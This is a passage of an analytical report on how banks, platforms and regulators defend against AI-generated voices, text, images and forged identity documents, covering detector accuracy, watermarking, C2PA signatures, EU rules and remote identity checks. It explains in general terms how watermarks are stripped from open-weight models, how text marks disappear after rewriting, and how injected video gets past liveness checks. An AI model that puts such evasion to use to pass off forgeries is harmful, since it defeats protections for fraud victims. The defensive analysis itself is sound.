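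Altman's "fully" goes further than the public tests showed. Cox's clone failed several times before it worked, and Vahl was calling from her own phone. But Altman's advice to banks was almost the same as what his company had published nearly 16 months earlier, and at least Santander and Halifax had defended their voice checks in the meantime.

### Voice checks in 2026

Some businesses are still adopting voice checks. In July 2026 the Vietnamese bank VietinBank publicised a new system that identifies callers from the first few seconds of ordinary conversation and keeps checking throughout the call. Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng* reports the bank's claim that nobody can copy a voice's characteristics exactly, but a clone only has to be close enough for the software to accept it. The system doesn't rely on a fixed phrase, so a thief would need a clone that can hold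 a conversation. ITPro's interviewees say that real-time cloning can already do this.

Other companies add a detector that looks for signs of artificial speech. In March 2026 Zoom announced that it would build Pindrop's voice authentication and fraud detection into its call-centre product, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*. A detector lets a bank keep the convenience of voice checks, but it has to recognise speech from unfamiliar cloning tools. A master's thesis defended in Brno in June 2026 concluded that no detector was yet reliable across different speech generators and sets of recordings, according to Centrum.cz.

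Losses from voice-cloning fraud are hard to estimate. Pindrop publishes striking growth rates, but they cover AI-driven fraud in general. Centrum.cz notes that Czech police usually don't say whether a telephone fraudster used a cloned voice or just a good impression. The FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual crime report in 2026, according to U.S. Bank's *BEC and deepfake fraud*.

In the largest recent loss involving a cloned voice, the fraudsters deceived a person rather than a voiceprint check. According to ITPro, Fideuram, an Italian private bank, reportedly lost $108 million in 2026 after someone received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive, followed by a call in an AI imitation of a lawyer's voice. Switching off a voice check wouldn't have stopped this fraud. Fideuram would have needed a rule that staff confirm large payments through a separate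 channel, such as by calling back on a number they already had.

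## Detection and provenance tools for generated text and images

Criminals could already buy voice cloning when OpenAI advised banks to stop using voices to identify customers. Developers of text and image generators kept control for longer. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019 to give others time to study it, and for about four and a half months in 2022 only their developers controlled the best image generators. Platforms, publishers and readers could use both periods to learn to recognise machine-made material.

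### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the full release the same day. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

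In August OpenAI announced that four research groups were studying the unreleased full model and the 774-million-parameter version. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether its text was still detectable after fine-tuning.

Cornell University researchers tested whether readers believed GPT-2's output. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from each model size out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasonably treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model, but most of the gain in credibility had been public since the 774-million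 version came out in August.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors did badly on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that someone was using a machine to write.

OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning another language model to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. It recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose machines wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy,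 about one flag in eleven is wrong.

OpenAI concluded that its detector was too weak to use without metadata, human judgement and public education. It also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, but that training a detector on such text made it more accurate and robust. Outsiders therefore needed samples from the withheld model to train good detectors, and OpenAI had published some in May with a simple detector. It released the better detector on the same day as the full model, so nobody outside the company could install it beforehand. OpenAI accepted that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

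### Who copied GPT-2

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size copy, and some, including the software company Hugging Face, had chosen similar staged releases. The two Brown University students published theirs some time between August and November. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that training their 1.5-billion-weight copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that publishing a large model would help defenders because large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI gave much the same reason when it released the full model's weights in November.

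Another replicator decided not to publish. *Addendum* explains that the model was probably not as good as OpenAI's, but that releasing it would still have some effect and would undermine the replicator's own argument for caution. In 2019, keeping such models exclusive depended partly on choices like this, because replication took only modest money and skill. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had already made OpenAI's caution pointless.

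In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that a determined actor could build such a model without its help. Over the previous nine months, researchers had done useful work on detection and shown fairly clearly that detection alone wouldn't be enough. There is less evidence that any platform was better protected in November than in February.

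### Four and a half months with image generators

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. People could use it only through OpenAI's service, which had filters against images of public figures and very toxic content. Google announced a similar model, Imagen, that spring but didn't release it.

A third company, the London startup Stability AI, closed the gap. ActuIA reports that the company said on 10 August 2022 that it would give about 1,000 researchers access to its model, Stable Diffusion, and released the model to the public on 22 August. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) also records the public release. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) had said to expect it "in the coming weeks" and noted that the model lacked DALL-E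 2's filters. OpenAI had mostly controlled the timetable for GPT-2, but in 2022 neither it nor Google had any say in when the gap closed. Anyone who waited for a firm sign had less than two weeks' notice.

Stable Diffusion differed from DALL-E in that "they released the whole thing" (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the download came with a program that removed unwanted images, and users could readily adjust its settings. The company asked people to use the model ethically and legally.

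Stock-photo agencies responded after the window for preparation had closed. Getty Images banned generated images in September 2022, mainly because it was unclear who held the copyright, and some art-sharing sites also banned them. In October Shutterstock agreed to sell images made with DALL-E 2, and in December Adobe said it would accept generated images on its stock site if contributors labelled them. The large social networks introduced their labels later. These were sensible business decisions, but they dealt with copyright and artists' income more than with deception. They also relied heavily on uploaders being honest, because nobody could reliably tell which images were generated.

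### A detector trained on the last generation

Before 2022 most fake photographs came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one program to make images and another to spot the fakes. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. Both kinds of model can leave faint regular patterns in an image, which a detector learns to recognise.

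The patterns are too weak to see in a single picture. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, brought them out by averaging. For each image X, they used a noise filter f to estimate the visible scene and subtracted it, which leaves the residual

R = X − f(X)

They then averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from one generator, which cancels most of the random noise and leaves whatever the generator adds to every image. Stable Diffusion left a strong pattern, as the GANs did, but DALL-E 2's was much weaker.

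Corvi and colleagues then tested four detectors on 5,000 real images and 1,000 fake ones from each of 12 generators. The best detector was trained on 362,000 images made by ProGAN, an older generator. They also trained a separate version on images from Latent Diffusion, the research model that Stable Diffusion grew out of. The table gives the detector's accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the fake images | Trained on ProGAN, original files | Trained on ProGAN, resized and compressed files | Trained on Latent Diffusion, resized and compressed files |
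|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.9% | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| StyleGAN2, a later GAN | 98.1% | 63.3% | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 62.1% | 58.1% | 99.7% |
| DALL-E 2 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

Social networks routinely resize and compress pictures, so the last two columns are closer to what a platform would face. A platform using the best detector of 2021 would have done little better than guessing against either new generator.

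A badly placed cut-off caused part of the failure. On original files, the ProGAN detector gave a DALL-E 2 picture a higher score than a real photograph about 95% of the time, but nearly all the scores fell on the "real" side of the cut-off. Corvi and colleagues combined the two versions of the detector and reset the cut-off for each generator, using only two real and two fake images. This brought accuracy to 97.2% on Stable Diffusion and 66.9% on DALL-E 2. A few samples from a defensive window can therefore help a lot, but a platform that receives an unknown picture doesn't know which generator's cut-off to use.

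The last column also casts doubt on whether defenders can prepare for an open-weight model by studying a closed one. A detector trained on Latent Diffusion images worked well on Stable Diffusion but failed on DALL-E 2. The study didn't include a detector trained on DALL-E 2 images, but the difference in patterns suggests that one would have struggled with Stable Diffusion. A platform that spent the summer of 2022 collecting DALL-E 2 images may well have prepared for the wrong generator. Latent Diffusion, an academic model that was already public, would have provided better samples.

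Developers can check this kind of transfer before a release. Corvi and colleagues mention an experiment in which NVIDIA, working with a DARPA research programme, asked teams to detect images from its generator StyleGAN3 without training on any of them, with encouraging results. In Corvi and colleagues' own tests, the best detector trained on ProGAN images was 91.2% accurate at telling StyleGAN3 images from real ones in original files, but only 58.3% accurate after the images were resized and compressed. Guessing would score 50%.

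Detectors for diffusion images have since improved. *Explainable Synthetic Image Detection through Diffusion Timestep Ensembling* (2025) reports 98.91% accuracy on ordinary test images and 95.89% on harder ones, and reports that the method also works on other diffusion models. The developers ran these tests themselves. Even if a platform's detector were 98.91% accurate on both real and fake images, about half the images it flagged would be real if 1% of uploads were fake.

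### Invisible watermarks

A developer can add a deliberate trace to generated content instead of searching for accidental ones. A watermarking system such as Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels or the frequencies in a recording too slightly for people to notice, but a program that has the pattern can detect the changes. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that such marks can survive cropping, compression and screenshots.

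A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to alter. A language model usually has several suitable candidates for the next word, and a secret key can make some of them slightly more likely to be chosen. Suppose the key favours half the possible words at each point. Ordinary text would use a favoured word about 50% of the time, and marked text perhaps 60%. In 200 words, marked text would have about 120 favoured words instead of 100, and ordinary text would reach at least 120 by chance about 3 times in 1,000. In 20 words, marked text would have about 12 instead of 10, and ordinary text would reach at least 12 by chance about a quarter of the time.

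The European rules don't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking reduces quality only below that length. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises her remarks and Anthropic's announcement that future Claude models will mark their text. Anthropic says its mark adds no hidden characters and can't identify the user.

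According to Infostart, a text watermark practically disappears if the user rewrites some of the sentences, translates the text into English and back, or runs it through an open-source model on their own computer.

### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. The camera or editing program records how it made the file, adds a code computed from the contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or its record has been altered.

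A signed record of a file's origin is much harder to fake than a label, but very easy to remove. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the record, so a missing record doesn't prove whether an image was generated. Plain text can't carry a signed record.

### Why open weights defeat the mark

The program that runs a model usually adds the watermark. For text, it uses the secret key when picking each word from the model's probabilities. For images, it often adds the pattern to the finished picture. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip this step, just as they can leave out a classifier. The sample code published with Stable Diffusion put an invisible watermark on every image, and users could switch it off by deleting a line or two.

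Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, so that the model produces it without a separate step. Fine-tuning may weaken the watermark, as it weakens refusals. A forger can also choose an older model that never had one.

Signing on a user's own machine also requires storing the secret key there, where a skilled user can copy it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) excuses companies from keeping keys confidential where a local installation makes that impossible. Someone with a copied key could attach an "AI-generated" record to a genuine photograph of a politician, who could then dismiss it as a fake.

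Signing genuine material is more durable. If a news agency signs its photographs, a forger with the best open-weight model still can't produce the agency's signature, because the model doesn't contain the signing key. Signing doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation or on recognising a particular generator, so a new open-weight release hardly affects it. But signatures help only people who check them, and most genuine pictures are still unsigned.

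### When each tool arrived

| Defence | Date | Place relative to the window |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and simple detector for GPT-2 | May 2019 | Inside the GPT-2 window |
| OpenAI's detector for the full GPT-2 | 5 November 2019 | On the day OpenAI ended it |
| The ProGAN detector that did best in Corvi's tests | 2021 | Before the image window |
| First version of the C2PA standard | January 2022 | Three months before the image window |
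| Corvi and colleagues' detector tests on diffusion images | November 2022 | Three months after it |
| SynthID for images | August 2023 | A year after it |
| EU duty to mark AI-made material | August 2026 | Four years after it |

The C2PA standard was ready in time, but few people used it. Wider use required camera makers, software companies and platforms to adopt it together, which would have been difficult in four and a half months. The tested detector for diffusion images was useful but late, and faster research in the summer of 2022 could have prevented the delay.

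### The European rules of 2026

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output so that machines can recognise it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December. Businesses must also visibly label any deepfakes they publish. They must label AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check does not count as proper review (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

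The Commission published a voluntary code in June that tells companies how to comply, and by the end of July about 190 organisations had signed it. Its drafters accepted that no single technique is good enough, so signatories must generally use both a signed record and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. For plain text they need only the watermark. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, though they may limit the text detector to verified experts because it is less reliable. As with other private detectors, restricting access hinders forgers but may shut out small schools and publishers.

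Marks are useful only if platforms check for them. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, detectors, signed records and watermarks. Meta labels posts on Facebook and Instagram when it finds standard signals or the user discloses AI. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the code gives limited assurance about what happens to marks as material moves between sites. Platforms may also have a commercial reason to be slow to label content. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that engagement falls significantly once people know that AI made something. Google, which signed the code, has warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse users.

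The EU AI Act reaches companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, but it doesn't cover individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home to make fake pictures of a classmate has no duty under Article 50 to label them, although other laws may forbid making them. A fraudster who sends a bank a generated identity document is unlikely to mark it. The rules should still make much ordinary AI material easier to identify, because most people use commercial services and won't bother to remove the marks. A platform that wants to identify the rest has to use detectors.

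## Identity checks against AI-made documents and faces

A bank that opens accounts online has only the images from the applicant's phone or computer to judge whether a document and a face are genuine. By the time the US Treasury warned banks about AI-made identity documents in November 2024, criminals had already used them to open accounts.

### How a remote identity check works

Laws against money laundering make banks find out who their customers are, which the industry calls "know your customer". American banks may ask for an unexpired government document with a photograph, such as a driving licence or passport, according to FinCEN (2024), the Treasury's financial crime agency. An online check usually has four steps:

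1. The applicant photographs the document. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable lines.
2. The bank, or a company it hires, checks the name, date of birth and document number against official or commercial records.
3. The applicant takes a selfie, and software compares the face with the photograph on the document.
4. A liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera. An active test asks the person to do something, while a passive test only analyses the picture.

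The American identity guidelines that Temoshok and colleagues revised in July 2025 set maximum error rates for three of these steps. Software may accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. When comparing faces, it may mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Liveness tests must accept fewer than 7% of attempts to fool them. The limit for documents is the loosest, perhaps because software examining a photograph can't feel raised lettering or tilt a hologram, as a clerk can.

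### A forged document or a substituted face

In one kind of attack, a criminal puts their own photograph on a document in somebody else's name. The selfie is real, so it matches the photograph and passes the liveness test. Only the first two steps can stop the criminal, and the second fails if the name and number belong to a real person. FinCEN reports that criminals combine AI-made images with stolen or invented personal details. Checking the records should catch the invented ones.

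In another kind of fraud, the criminal has a genuine document and needs to look like its owner. Inspecting the document doesn't expose the fraud, and neither does comparing faces, because a good AI-made face closely resembles the photograph. The bank therefore depends on the liveness test. The criminal can try to fool the camera with a mask or a screen (a presentation attack) or feed prepared video into the system in place of what the camera sees (an injection attack). According to Biometric Update, Kévin Carta, who runs the testing company CLR Labs, thinks good liveness tests can easily spot a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

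### Was there ever a window?

In February 2024, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* described OnlyFake, a site that sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each. 404 Media ordered a California driving licence with details it chose. The picture looked like a photo of a card lying on a carpet. 404 Media used another of the site's fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

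The fake-ID site OnlyFake claimed to use neural networks, and the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks* (2024) classes the case as an AI incident. Bitcoinist noted that the investigation hadn't shown that generative AI made the documents. If the site used ordinary image software, photographed documents were already unsafe as proof of identity, even without AI, and withholding a model wouldn't have changed that. If the site used AI, criminals could already make such documents with it by early 2024.

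OnlyFake went offline after the article, but Gadget Review's *U.S. Arrests OnlyFake Operator Accused of Selling 10,000 AI-Generated Fake IDs* reports that FBI agents bought fake licences and passports from it that May and June. Customers could order up to 1,000 documents at a time.

OpenAI added a much stronger image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, more than a year after the OnlyFake article. By then, Stable Diffusion had been available to download for two and a half years. Banks had also reported more suspected deepfakes to FinCEN since 2023, and FinCEN noted that users could modify open-source tools to get round the tools' controls. Criminals therefore had usable tools before the best-known closed service offered them, as with voice cloning. OpenAI could at most have delayed forgery by people who would ask ChatGPT for a fake licence but wouldn't look for a criminal site.

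The first usable face substitution is harder to date. But *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a European specification for detecting injected faces and other biometric data began in October 2023. The industry evidently regarded such attacks as a problem by then.

### The Treasury's alert

FinCEN published its alert on 13 November 2024, nine months after the OnlyFake article. Criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often missed the fakes at first and discovered them when they reviewed an account's opening documents again. FinCEN relied on banks' suspicions and didn't publish a count. It asked banks to include the same search term in future reports, which should make cases easier to count.

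FinCEN suggested that banks search the internet for the applicant's photograph, compare several documents for inconsistencies and ask the applicant to respond live by audio or video. It also advised staff to be wary of applicants who repeatedly blame technical trouble or ask to switch to another means of communication. FinCEN acknowledged that criminals can also generate live responses, though these may contain mistakes. A bank could take these measures within weeks, without access to any AI model, but the fraud was already happening when FinCEN gave the advice.

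### What government tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally but didn't publish the companies' names. It set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure.

Face comparison had the best results in the RIVR tests. Ten of 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the median system was about 11 times as likely to confuse two people with similar demographic characteristics as two people picked at random, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

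Document checks did worst. The testers used genuine documents from Maryland and California and fakes from a Homeland Security laboratory. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one did acceptably on both measures, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. If OnlyFake's documents passed at the same rate, the system would accept 138 from a package of 1,000. Another system rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

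These results don't measure how well the systems detect AI-made documents, because nothing indicates that AI made the laboratory's fakes. A generated picture might be easier to detect if the software checks that a physical card is present, or harder if it looks for traces of editing.

In the liveness tests, three of six active systems and one of 12 passive systems stopped enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The best passive system let through 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and took 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of real people, who would then need another way to prove their identity. The tests used only presentation attacks, so the results don't show how well the systems resist injected video.

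### Standards for injected video

The American guidelines of July 2025 tell identity-checking companies to look for signs that images don't come from a real camera, and for manipulation in everything an applicant submits. Companies must also capture the document live and check that it is physically present, which would have made OnlyFake's carpet picture harder to use. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that even live capture and liveness tests can't stop every such attack. Private banks don't have to follow the guidelines.

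In Europe, the standards organisation CEN approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* in October 2024 and published it in November. The specification describes how to test systems that detect injected media. Companies previously had an international standard for testing against presentation attacks but none for injection attacks, according to ID Tech. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. Providers were still commissioning assessments against it in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*.

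### Reading a chip instead of a photograph

Modern passports and many identity cards contain a chip that holds the owner's details and photograph, signed with the issuing government's secret key. A phone can read the chip, and a bank's software can check the signature. A better image generator doesn't help a forger produce that signature.

A chip doesn't prove who is holding the document, though. The liveness test still has to catch a thief who uses a genuine passport with a substituted face. Some honest applicants also have no chipped document or suitable phone.

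From April 2027, banks and credit card companies in Japan must read the chip in a My Number card (the national identity card) or driving licence before opening an account remotely. The Japan Times reports that the police will prohibit photographs and photocopies because forgeries are becoming harder to detect. The police announced the rule in June 2025, but Hayashi, Tsuta and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, trace the idea to a government plan from June 2023. Biometric Update reports that, after criminals used forged My Number cards, the government also planned an app that lets businesses read the card's chip without a PIN.

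The European Union chose digital wallets, phone apps that hold identity details and other records that a bank can verify. A user can prove they are over 18, for instance, without revealing their date of birth. Every member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, and some private companies must accept the wallets a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

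### Which measures did AI prompt?

| Measure | Under way by | Published or due to take effect | Connection with AI fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's alert | 2023, when reports of fraud began rising | November 2024 | Direct |
| European specification on injection | October 2023 | November 2024 | Partial, as it covers any injected biometric data |
| Revised American guidelines | 2024, when a second draft came out | July 2025 | Direct for the rules on forged media |
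| Japanese chip rule | June 2023 | April 2027 | Forgery in general |
| European wallets | 2024, when the EU passed the law | December 2026 | None evident |

Only the alert was entirely a response to AI, and it followed frauds that banks had already reported. NIST was revising its guidelines anyway and lists deepfake controls among many additions. The Japanese and European projects would probably have gone ahead without generative AI, since governments also wanted to stop ordinary forgery and make online services easier to use.

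Japan's change will take almost four years from the government's plan to the rule, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models. Japan will have the stronger defence because it started the change for other reasons.

### How far chip checks had spread by late 2026

In late 2026, Japanese banks could still open accounts from photographs, and the American guidelines accepted photographed documents. Some banks voluntarily read the chips in identity documents, but neither country's law yet required this to open an account online.

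In November 2026 no national European digital identity wallet had official certification, and Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*.

Estimates of how many countries would have their digital identity wallets ready on time varied widely. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported in October that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would miss the deadline. A month earlier, Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок* had predicted that only Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands would be late. Some countries are adapting existing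 apps, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a finished wallet.

Mediapool also reported that banks must accept wallets from July 2027. But customers don't have to use one, and companies mustn't disadvantage those who don't, so banks will have to keep another way to open an account. If that way still relies on photographs, a criminal with a forged document can choose it. Japan's ban on photographs will close that route for remote applications.
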